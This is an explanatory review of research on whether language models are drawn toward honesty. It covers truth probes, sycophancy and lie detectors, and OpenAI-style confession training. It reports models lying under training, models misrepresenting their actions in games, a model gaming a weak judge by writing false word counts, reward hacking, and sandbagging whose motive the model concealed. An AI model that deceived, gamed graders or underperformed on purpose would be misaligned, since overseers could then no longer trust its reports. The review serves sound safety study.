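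Yuan and colleagues also compared the dilemmas on which reasoning switched different models from deception to honesty. For an average pair of models, of the dilemmas on which at least one switched, both switched on only 17%. They infer that the effect depends more on each model's peculiarities than on the dilemma. Chance could also contribute, because two models that could each answer a dilemma either way will often answer it differently.

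### Three ways to disturb an answer

Yuan and colleagues proposed that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of a model's activations than deceptive ones. As the model writes, it moves around and is more likely to end up in the larger region. They tested this with three kinds of disturbance:

- Paraphrasing: they changed the wording and punctuation of a dilemma and the order of its options.
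- Resampling: the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the same dilemma. They grouped these by the first recommendation and counted how often the other four differed from it.
- Noise: while the model wrote, they added random numbers to its activations in one layer of the network at every step. The noise was about 2% as large as the activations themselves.

Under every disturbance tested, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than honest answers flipped to deceptive ones. For paraphrasing and resampling, this held for both sets of dilemmas and at every length of reasoning. Honest answers reportedly flipped very rarely, while a substantial share of deceptive answers flipped.

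### How often a mostly honest model would flip anyway

The two flip rates can differ even if honesty is no more stable than deception. The following calculation is not from Yuan and colleagues, and its flip counts are invented. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas, 80 honestly and 20 deceptively, and then answers them all again. This time, 8 of the honest answers become deceptive and 8 of the deceptive ones become honest, so the totals are again 80 and 20.

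| First answer | Number | Flipped on the second try | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Deceptive | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The same number of answers changed from deceptive to honest as from honest to deceptive. Deceptive answers changed at four times the rate only because there were fewer of them to begin with.

This holds for any two interchangeable samples, meaning samples that differ only in which one comes first. If *h* is the share of honest answers and *s* is the share that switches in each direction, honest answers flip at a rate of *s/h* and deceptive ones at *s/(1 − h)*. The deceptive rate is *h/(1 − h)* times the honest rate, which equals the odds of an honest answer. These odds are 4 to 1 for a model that is honest 80% of the time and 9 to 1 for one that is honest 90% of the time. As longer reasoning makes a model more honest, its deceptive answers will therefore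 look more fragile relative to its honest ones, even if their stability hasn't changed.

The gap can appear even when some deceptive answers never flip. Suppose the model always answers 70 dilemmas honestly, always answers 10 deceptively, and is equally likely to give either answer to the remaining 20. On average, it gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers, and on a second try 5 switch each way. About 6% of honest answers and 25% of deceptive ones flip, again a ratio of 4 to 1, even though half of the deceptive answers never flip.

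If a disturbance occurs between the two samples, the odds of honesty in the first sample are the baseline for comparing how often deceptive and honest answers flip. Suppose the first sample has 80 honest answers and 20 deceptive ones, so the odds are 4 to 1, and noise flips 10% of the honest answers and 60% of the deceptive ones. The model loses 8 honest answers and gains 12, for a new total of 84. The share of honest answers rises whenever the flip rate of deceptive answers divided by that of honest answers is larger than the odds, and that rise is the evidence of a pull towards honesty.

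Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to its user, face the same problem. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven frontier models whether the conduct in short moral stories was wrong, pushed back on their answers and asked again. They compared each conversation with a copy without the user's objection.

Huang and Zhang replaced a model's usual answer to a story with one it gave less often, then had the user express a fairly confident opposing opinion. Nine of the ten models compared went back to their usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than without the replacement, almost regardless of what the user said. Huang and Zhang conclude that these flips mostly show models returning to their typical answers rather than deferring to the user. In a mostly honest model, the deceptive answer will often be the less usual one too.

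### Which results pass the check

The resampling test cannot show that honesty is more stable. All five pieces of reasoning come from the same model with the same settings, so they are interchangeable. The ratio of the flip rates must therefore equal the odds of honesty, apart from sampling error. Yuan and colleagues do not report a correction for this.

Paraphrasing has the same problem if the original wording is just one of several equivalent versions. It might pass the check if the original differed systematically from the paraphrases, but then that difference would need an explanation. The order of the options might also cause some of the flips, because Yuan and colleagues found that the models tended to choose whichever option came last.

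Adding noise is a better test, because the noisy runs do differ from the ordinary ones. But a little noise early on can change one word, and the model may then write something quite different, much as it would in a fresh sample. To separate the effect of noise from ordinary variation, researchers would need to compare the noisy runs with fresh runs without added noise.

Yuan and colleagues also tried noise with token-forcing, where the model writes no reasoning that could take a different course. The noise then had no significant effect, except in Gemma 3 12B on DailyDilemmas. They suggest that the noise builds up over many reasoning steps until the model escapes the deceptive region, whereas with token-forcing they applied it only once. This is possible, but ordinary variation would also explain the result if it caused most of the flips in the reasoning test.

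In another test, Yuan and colleagues tracked the model's choice as it reasoned by forcing an answer after each sentence. They measured the length of segments, which are unbroken runs of sentences with the same forced answer. To keep the larger number of honest final answers from skewing the result, they used dilemmas in which the model's immediate and final answers differed, with equal numbers changing in each direction. In Gemma 3 4B, honest segments were longer than deceptive ones on average, and reasoning that ended in deception switched between honest and deceptive answers more often. Honest segments also tended to lengthen more consistently as the reasoning went on (an average rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.57 for deceptive segments).

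Honest and deceptive segments alternate, so a piece of reasoning contains about equal numbers of each. If the honest segments are longer, the model spent more of its reasoning on the honest side. This is a real lean towards honesty, and it appears even though half of the final answers were deceptive. But nobody was disturbing the model, so the result doesn't show how well either state resists disturbance. Yuan and colleagues also found that segments on the side the model eventually abandoned were short, with no significant difference in length between honest and deceptive ones.

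The instruction to deliberate was often enough to make an answer honest before the model had written any reasoning. The proposed explanation, movement through the model's activations during writing, cannot account for those cases. The wording of the instruction may have made the model more careful, in which case some of the benefit attributed to reasoning comes from the prompt.

### Paths between answers

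The most direct test of the shape of the two regions started with two pieces of reasoning that led to the same kind of recommendation and the same letter. Yuan and colleagues took the activations just before the final letter in each, and moved in small steps from one set of activations to the other. At each step, they checked whether the letter still had a probability above one half. If a region is wide and has no gaps, the probability should stay above one half all the way. They repeated the test with added noise as large as the activations themselves. The table shows the share of paths that stayed above one half throughout:

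| Model | Honest, no noise | Deceptive, no noise | Honest, with noise | Deceptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

The test used equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs for each model, so the base rate of honest answers does not produce the gap. The gap is large in Olmo and the larger Gemma. The other two models show no gap without noise and only a small one with this much noise. Qwen's gap comes from 8 of 192 pairs and could easily be chance. The activations behind deceptive answers were also less alike than those behind honest answers in Olmo and the larger Gemma, while the other two models showed almost no difference.

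These results are the study's best evidence for a wider region of honesty, at least in some models, but they may partly reflect how certain the models were. If a model gives more of its deceptive answers on dilemmas where it is undecided, those answers will lie closer to the edge of their region. Huang and Zhang found that mild pressure changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model was divided than on stories where it always gave the same answer.

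Researchers could use the same kind of sorting here, comparing dilemmas on which a model is honest 90% of the time with dilemmas on which it is deceptive 90% of the time, and disturbing both equally. If the deceptive answers still flipped more often than the honest ones, uncertainty would not explain the difference.

### Advice about honesty and honest advice

In one dilemma from Yuan and colleagues' study, a babysitter gives a chicken sandwich to the hungry child of strict vegetarians, and the parents find the wrapper and ask who ate the sandwich. Gemma 3 27B weighed both options at length and recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child. Yuan and colleagues count this answer as deceptive. But if the model believed that lying was the better option, it was honest when it said so. The study measures whether models recommend honesty, which is different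 from whether they say what they believe.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied recommendations because they are easier to control, and that a model under pressure might act differently. The consequences also fall on the person in the dilemma, so the model has nothing of its own to hide. A model could reliably advise people to admit their mistakes and still give a false account of its own.

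All of the models had also been trained to follow instructions, and Yuan and colleagues ask whether that training makes deceptive answers fragile. If it does, developers created the wider region of honesty through training, so it doesn't show that honesty is natural. Running the same tests on models trained only to predict text would help settle this. The study also kept the weights fixed, so it doesn't show whether honesty would survive further training. Fine-tuning experiments test that more directly.

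For a test closer to self-report, researchers could give a model a programming task with a tempting shortcut and log what it does. They could then ask whether it took the shortcut, once with noise added to its activations and once in a fresh run without noise. If the model admitted the shortcut more often with noise, that would be evidence of a pull towards honesty, provided the noise didn't also make it confess to shortcuts it never took.

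## Experiments on whether models prefer and represent truth

A model can honestly admit to taking a shortcut only if it has a belief about what it did. The argument that honesty is simple to learn rests on the assumption that models already have such beliefs and that reporting them is a small extra step. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by training small models on contradictory data to see whether they come to favour the correct answers, and by searching the activations of larger models for a signal that separates true statements from false ones.

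A model could pass either test without being honest, because honesty requires its answers to depend on what it represents as true. When a language model continues a post on a flat-earth forum, its activations might encode that the Earth is round even as it predicts "flat" as the next word, because that word fits the post. Another model might favour the right answer to every sum only because it is the most common answer in the training text, without any internal signal that marks it as true.

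### Correct and incorrect solutions in the same data

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so the two kinds were equally common. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule, as if a pupil made the same mistake in every long multiplication.

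Researchers usually measure whether a model prefers correct solutions by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to a single wrong one. This pairwise test can indicate a preference where there is none. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and 12 possible wrong ones. Half the solutions in the data are correct, but the model can't predict which error each of the others will contain. If it matches these frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one, so the model scores 100% on the pairwise test.

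Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ))

In the example, the share is 50 / (50 + 50), or 50%. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% however many wrong answers there are, so a higher share indicates a preference for correct solutions. The table shows the main results, averaged over four training runs for each size:

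| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: summed share | One false rule: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model's summed share is 9 points above the no-preference value, and its pairwise accuracy is 37 points above it.

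The three smaller models show no preference for correct solutions. Small models also spread probability over wrong answers they have never seen, so their low shares don't mean they preferred errors. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave correct answers a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. This spread could also hide a weak preference for correct solutions. On a second set of problems, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters and again reached about 59% at 86 million.

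### Errors that follow a rule

When one false rule produced the errors, models of every size failed to favour the correct solutions, giving them more probability in only 43.5–48.8% of pairs. These shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7–49.3%. The pairwise test is fair here too, because each problem has only one wrong solution. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models favoured it in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they favoured it in 90%.

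Krestnikov found the same with ordinary text. He altered Wikipedia paragraphs with one consistent set of substitutions, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in 46–49% of pairs.

A further experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, tested whether the predictability of errors matters. Krestnikov scored all the models against the same kind of list of possible wrong answers, but varied how wrong answers were chosen from such lists for the training data. When the choice was random, the correct answers' share was 54.5–56.8%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, so that a model could learn which error to expect, the share fell to 43.1–44.7%.

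This doesn't show that the models adopted the false system. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the specific wrong answer used in the data. The rest of the probability was spread over other wrong answers, so the model may just have become less sure of the correct one. Krestnikov says he cannot settle this with the data he saved.

He had originally explained the preference by compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and a correct system of mathematics might be cheaper to store than a collection of unrelated errors. He tested this in two ways and withdrew the explanation after both tests failed to support it:

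- He increased the number of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the summed share hardly moved (47.9% to 47.8%).
- He made a single false rule longer by having it draw on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models resist falsehoods that take more space to store, the correct share should rise with the length of the table. At 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

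The rule with one constant is also an exception to the main finding, because models favoured the correct answers over it even though it was perfectly consistent. Krestnikov has no confirmed explanation for this.

These results weaken one possible support for the simplicity argument, the claim that training already favors truth because truth is shorter to describe. They also limit Kelly's claim that falsehoods fit badly with the rest of a model's training text. His claim seems to hold weakly for scattered errors, but a falsehood that belongs to a consistent system can fit as well as the truth.

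The falsehoods that matter most for honesty are often consistent. A human simulator copies its evaluator's predictable mistakes. A stock denial such as "No, I always follow the instructions" is even more regular than a false rule in arithmetic. If larger models learn as Krestnikov's did, training them to predict text does little to favour accurate self-reports over such denials. But his models were small, most of his data was formal mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

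### A direction for truth

A model that predicts falsehoods may still represent them as false. At each layer of a network, the activations for a statement form a list of numbers (4,096 in the language model Llama 3.1 8B), which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If a flat boundary separates the points for true statements from those for false statements, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is a truth direction. A linear probe finds this direction by learning a weight for each number, and scores a statement by the weighted sum.

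Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A score of 0 means the probe separates the statements perfectly but has true and false reversed.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount how research on truth directions developed. In 2023, Burns and colleagues separated true from false statements without labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark then reported truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that an earlier set of probes failed on negated statements, which suggested that those probes had learned something other than truth.

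Poulis and colleagues found that this failure depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost always right on the first kind of sentence and almost always wrong on the second. We would expect this if the probes detected whether a city and a country belong together, because the negated sentences are true when they don't. In the middle layers, probes trained on the first kind of sentence also worked on the second.

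For statements that take some working out, such as arithmetic or claims about how many cities on a list are in a given country, the truth signal appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred less well. A model may therefore have a clear truth signal for facts it can recall but a weaker one for conclusions it has to compute, which often include whether it really solved a problem.

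### Why predicting text would produce a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that even a network trained only to predict text benefits from keeping track of truth, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, after an author claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a good predictor should assign a higher probability to the same author claiming that the Earth is flat.

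Their evidence that real text has this property is thin. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events that annotators marked as certainly false appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels show whether an event happened, so an article that accurately reports two cancelled meetings might count as a cluster of falsehoods.

They tested the mechanism in a very small network. Each training example contained two subject-attribute pairs, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with his nationality. The attributes were either both correct or both random. When the first pair is false, the network's stored answer for the second subject is unlikely to help, so a network that can detect false pairs can better predict the second attribute.

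The size of the benefit follows from a short calculation. Let ρ be the share of examples that are true. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether an example is true saves the following number of bits when predicting the last attribute:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is a full bit when half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network developed a linear truth signal, but only after about 7,500 batches of training data, whereas it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000.

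The signal comes from comparing the stored attribute with the one in the text. If they match, the two activations partly cancel, leaving a smaller total. Normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, then amplifies what remains, so the network predicts its stored answer for the second subject more confidently. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one way a truth signal can arise, but doubt that the same mechanism applies unchanged in large models.

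They did find a related effect in Llama 3 8B. The model gave the correct ending of a factual statement about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. They then shifted the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences.

On this account, the model develops a truth signal because it improves predictions, partly by helping the model continue false text with more falsehoods. In the small network, "true" also just means "most common in the training data". A system could use such a signal to be honest, but the pressure to predict text that produced the signal does not favour honesty.

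### How far truth directions carry over

If a model had one general truth signal, honesty could be a very short policy, because the same rule would connect the model's beliefs to its answers on every subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how general the signal is in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

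The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected. The second was sycophancy, which Ying and colleagues tested by asking the model a science question, then asking again after a user with relevant expertise had given a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

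Some of those switches may not have been lies. If a user claims a doctorate in mathematics and gives an answer, a model might reasonably become less sure of its own, and a truth probe should not flag an answer that the model has sincerely come to accept. But sincere changes of mind cannot easily explain why probes trained on ordinary truths detected the sycophantic answers better in the 70-billion-parameter model's original version, trained only to predict text, than in the chat version (0.74 against 0.62). Smaller models showed a similar gap. Assistant training therefore seems to have made the models represent sycophantic falsehoods less like other falsehoods.

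A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They also tested whether answers depend on these directions by shifting activations along them in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones. The general direction slightly reduced it, even though it was the best for detecting falsehood across subjects. This may be because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

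Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes generalized well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase at the end of every conversation considerably improved generalization to the longer conversations.

Some probes that seem to detect truth are detecting something else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions in roles such as flat-earther or medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer in its default assistant role, even if it fitted the character. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested scored well at first, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer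 followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction.

Several of the probes did much worse when true and false answers followed the same instruction. The probe developed for *Did You Lie?* reads activations as the model answers a question about whether it just lied. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

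A further test showed that many of the probes were tracking whether an answer followed instructions rather than whether it was true. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One answer was "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and the other was "[11]", which is wrong but has the right ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, mostly far below, so they rated the answer with the right brackets as the truthful one. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed in several other tests.

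Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on data in which obeying the instruction often meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.98 with the role-playing instructions held constant and passed the brackets test perfectly. This suggests that Llama represents what the default assistant takes to be true, even while playing a character who believes otherwise. The model's activations also separate obedient answers from disobedient ones just as clearly. If a short policy can read off whether an answer is true, another can presumably read off whether it follows the instruction, so the existence of a truth signal gives no reason to expect training to pick the truthful policy.

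For the same reason, these findings only weakly support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Truth signals appear in several model families, as the hypothesis predicts for a natural concept, but the models have similar designs and learn from similar text.

### Whether lying takes more computation

Another part of the simplicity argument holds that lying takes extra work. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, measured how much models write while reasoning before they answer. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for truth. The table shows the typical length of the reasoning compared with truth-telling:

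| Model | Lying | Speaking without regard for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.1 times as long | 1.1 times as long |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Gemma sometimes answered without any reasoning, which the table leaves out. It did so in 28% of its answers as a truth-teller but only 6% as a liar.

Lying did take longer. In their written reasoning, the models often worked out the correct answer first, ruled it out, and then chose among the three wrong ones, which may explain the extra length. Speaking without regard for truth took about as much reasoning as lying, and even more in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had predicted that it would take the least, since such a speaker has no need to find out what is true.

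The difficulty is especially clear with GPT-OSS, which still chose the correct answer 76% of the time when told to disregard truth, yet its reasoning was twice as long as a truth-teller's. Much of that extra reasoning probably came before true answers. Morales and colleagues suggest that the models may have used it to work out what an unusual role required, or to reconcile the role with their training to be honest. If so, the extra length partly reflects how thoroughly developers have trained these models. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning tends to lead such models back to honest recommendations.

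A useful control would be to ask the model for the correct answer in a code where "B" stands for "A", "C" for "B" and so on. The model would have to find the correct answer and then give a different letter, but it wouldn't be lying. If this took as much reasoning as lying does, the extra reasoning in lying would come from the additional step and the odd instruction.

Models instructed to lie also don't have to decide whether a lie is worthwhile or whether anyone would catch it, which is the work that matters most for a strategic liar. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) comes closer to testing that case. In the study, 18 models played simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players could first tell each other what they planned to do. Every model misrepresented its actions in at least some conditions, and the models generally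 did so more often when it benefited them. According to Morales and colleagues, a later version of the study found that four models reasoned at greater length when they misrepresented their actions without being told to. This is better evidence that lying takes extra reasoning, though games that give a model a reason to deceive may also need more thought.

All of these figures measure how much a model writes. A network runs through the same layers for each word whether its answer is true or false, so a lie given without extra reasoning takes no longer than the truth. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) examines the layers of Llama 3.1 8B after the model is told to lie about the capital of Australia. The lie begins to take shape in the middle layers while the model processes the formatting markers just before its answer. This shows where the model computes the lie, but not that lying takes more computation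 than telling the truth.

Even a real cost would favour honesty in training only if training penalised it, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning.

### From a belief to a report

*Did You Lie?* shows that a model can act on a belief and deny having it when asked. The researchers trained a model to treat its user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it claimed to have no information. Because the researchers deliberately trained this combination, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

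A model trained to make a false statement may have learned only to repeat it, or may have come to believe it, and in either case it would not be lying. The researchers therefore looked in new situations for signs that a model held the belief it was supposed to be lying about. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held such beliefs. A lie detector may therefore fail on these models because the detector is bad or because the models weren't lying.

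In the models with better-verified beliefs, training to lie seems to have changed the signal itself. The researchers' own probe had a median balanced accuracy of 81% on models told to lie and 65% on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly clears, so guessing gives 50%. To test whether the particular behaviour caused the drop, the researchers told models without this training to hide a user's gender in the same way, and the probe scored 85%. The drop on the trained versions therefore probably came from the training.

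This bears on the claim that a dishonest model would return to honesty. If the model's beliefs stayed easy to read however it had learned to lie, further training would only have to reconnect its answers to those beliefs. The weaker signal suggests that learning to lie may disrupt more than that connection. The signal could also have moved to a part of the model's representations where a probe trained on other lies would miss it.

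The evidence gives some support to the idea that honesty is a natural attractor for questions about the world, because models often represent whether a familiar statement is true, and an honest policy could use that knowledge rather than learn it from scratch. The support is much weaker for self-reports, because nearly all of these probes were trained on statements about things like cities, science and translations. A probe's success at recognising a false claim about Paris isn't evidence about whether the model represents what it would do if nobody were checking. *Did You Lie?* warns that even an honest model could probably have harmful goals without being aware enough of them to report them. Researchers could test whether models represent the truth about their own behaviour by having a model predict what it will do, observing what it then does, and checking whether its activations had separated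 the accurate predictions from the inaccurate ones.

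## Experiments that train models to report on themselves honestly

If developers can't rely on a model to describe its own behaviour honestly, they can try to train it to do so. Three research groups published such experiments around the end of 2025. OpenAI had models write confessions, Anthropic compared ways of making lying models honest, and a third group taught a model to admit small factual errors. All three rewarded or demonstrated honest reports, so a rise in honesty doesn't by itself show that models are drawn to it. The experiments provide better evidence about whether an imperfect judge can reward honesty, and how far honesty spreads beyond the cases used in training.

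### A second output, rewarded only for honesty

In OpenAI's method, a confession is a report that the model writes after it has answered. The model lists the objectives its answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one and why, and reports any doubts or judgment calls. Another model, the judge, scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the crime.

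Because the judge doesn't need an answer key, developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks, not just specially built traps, and can increase confession training along with the rest of training.

Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the "path of least resistance", the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing code that works and a 50% chance of writing code that fools the grader, so cheating is more likely to earn reward. If it cheats, an honest confession is easy to write, because the model can show how it fooled the tests. The confession is also easy to check, because the judge only has to verify one specific admission instead of searching the code for every possible fault.

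Rewarding the task and the confession separately leaves the incentive to cheat in place. A model has a 50% chance of the task reward if it cheats and a 10% chance if it makes an honest attempt, and in either case it can earn the full confession reward by confessing honestly. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

### When confessing pays

Suppose the judge gives one point to a confession it accepts and nothing to one it rejects. A model that has cheated can admit it or leave it out of the confession. If the judge wrongly rejects a share *m* of honest admissions and catches a share *d* of omissions, admitting scores 1 − *m* on average and omitting scores 1 − *d*. Admitting therefore scores higher on average when *m* is smaller than *d*.

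Barak and colleagues consider a judge that accepts false confessions half the time. Honest confessions then score higher on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of them. In an online discussion of the method, a critic gave an example in which leaving out a fault scores higher. A model has subtly tampered with a measurement, and it can confess to a few trivial faults without mentioning the tampering. The critic supposed that the judge would notice the tampering 0.1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of it 5% of the time and mark it down.

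| | Omissions the judge catches (*d*) | Honest admissions it rejects (*m*) | Average reward for omitting | Average reward for admitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's example | 50% | Under 50% | 0.5 | Over 0.5 |
| The critic's example | 0.1% | 5% | 0.999 | 0.95 |

The same inequality covers both examples, so the dispute is about which example each kind of misbehaviour resembles. A judge can easily check an admission of a crude hack, and has some chance of finding the hack unaided. Subtle tampering may be hard to explain, and a claim that "nothing went wrong" is as hard to check as the original answer. A human simulator, which predicts the judge's verdict, would confess to exactly the faults the judge could find. The critic expected confessions to work for flagrant hacks but not for systems far more capable than their judges.

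OpenAI's researchers replied that a model cannot predict its judge perfectly, and that a judge is very unlikely to reject an admission backed by evidence. They were also exploring judges with more computing time than the model, and heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering or judgment call. With the critic's numbers, the judge would catch only one omission in a thousand, so the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward. Alternatively, the judge would have to catch over 5% of omissions, about fifty times as many.

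The critic suggested a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst thing a model accurately confesses. If the judge understands 95% of honest accounts, a bonus of a little over 5% of the ordinary reward is enough. If it understands only 20%, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward. A bonus that large might also encourage a model to misbehave so it has something to confess, unless developers keep the confession reward from influencing the first answer.

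These calculations give a model no reason to be honest when it is nearly certain that it is no longer in training, a situation the critic thought was fairly common. One of OpenAI's researchers hoped that training could turn honest confession into a reflex, just as a model trained to type an exclamation mark after every "apple" would keep doing it however intelligent it was. The researcher expected a capable model to notice such a reflex and work around it, for instance by writing misleading material for itself to read before it confessed. OpenAI did not yet know how to prevent this, but the researcher thought it would be progress if models had to do this to deceive anyone. Soares predicts a similar problem for a trained aversion to deception. If he is right, developers would have to maintain the reflex as the model improved.

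### Training near the break-even point

A model's chances of convincing its judge can change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using small models and a reward much like the one for confessions. A model reads a program and calls it correct or buggy. "Correct" always earns *b* points, because no test can prove it. "Buggy" earns *r* points, but only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, honestly calling a buggy program buggy earns *pr* on average, while bluffing that it is correct earns *b*. The model should therefore stay honest when *pr/b* is above 1.

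Most of their experiments used logic puzzles with the same kind of reward. Honesty ended above 20% in every run with a starting ratio above 1. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to 68–85%, because the model got better at backing up its honest verdicts. In four control runs, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, at a rate equal to the model's success rate before training. Improving then didn't increase the model's reward, and honesty collapsed every time.

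The critic's example happens to have almost the same ratio, 0.95 to 0.999. The figures for logic puzzles may not carry over to confessions, but they show that silence can start with a small advantage and still lose it if practice makes honest accounts more convincing. Practice could also make a model better at hiding things, which these experiments don't test because the bluff already earns a reward every time.

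When the honest verdict was rewarded too heavily, at a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct and called most of the rest buggy. A large bonus for serious confessions might similarly lead a model to confess to things it never did.

### A judge that the model learned to fool

OpenAI's researchers also tested confessions with a deliberately weak judge. They asked a model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of the answers that had wrong word counts.

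The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the share of failed answers that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%. Confessions were also highly accurate when the answer did follow the instructions, so the model hadn't just learned to confess every time. Barak and colleagues think even a poor judge can verify a failure once the model has pointed it out. These results support the claim that training can reward honesty through an imperfect judge, at least where an admission is easy to check.

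The experiment had no control run with the same word-count training but no confession training. Sam Marks, who worked on the Anthropic study by Wang and colleagues, doubted that confessions would have got worse in such a run. In unpublished experiments on a similar coding task, he had not seen models become more likely to conceal their hacks as they learned to hack. He weakly expected confessions to improve even without a reward, while OpenAI's researchers expected no improvement. If Marks is right, some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more familiar with its own hack.

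### Confessing to an act but not to its motive

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests that were unlike the training tasks and each targeted a particular kind of bad behaviour. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often reported that the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less often reported being unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

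Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The model read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid triggering this rule.

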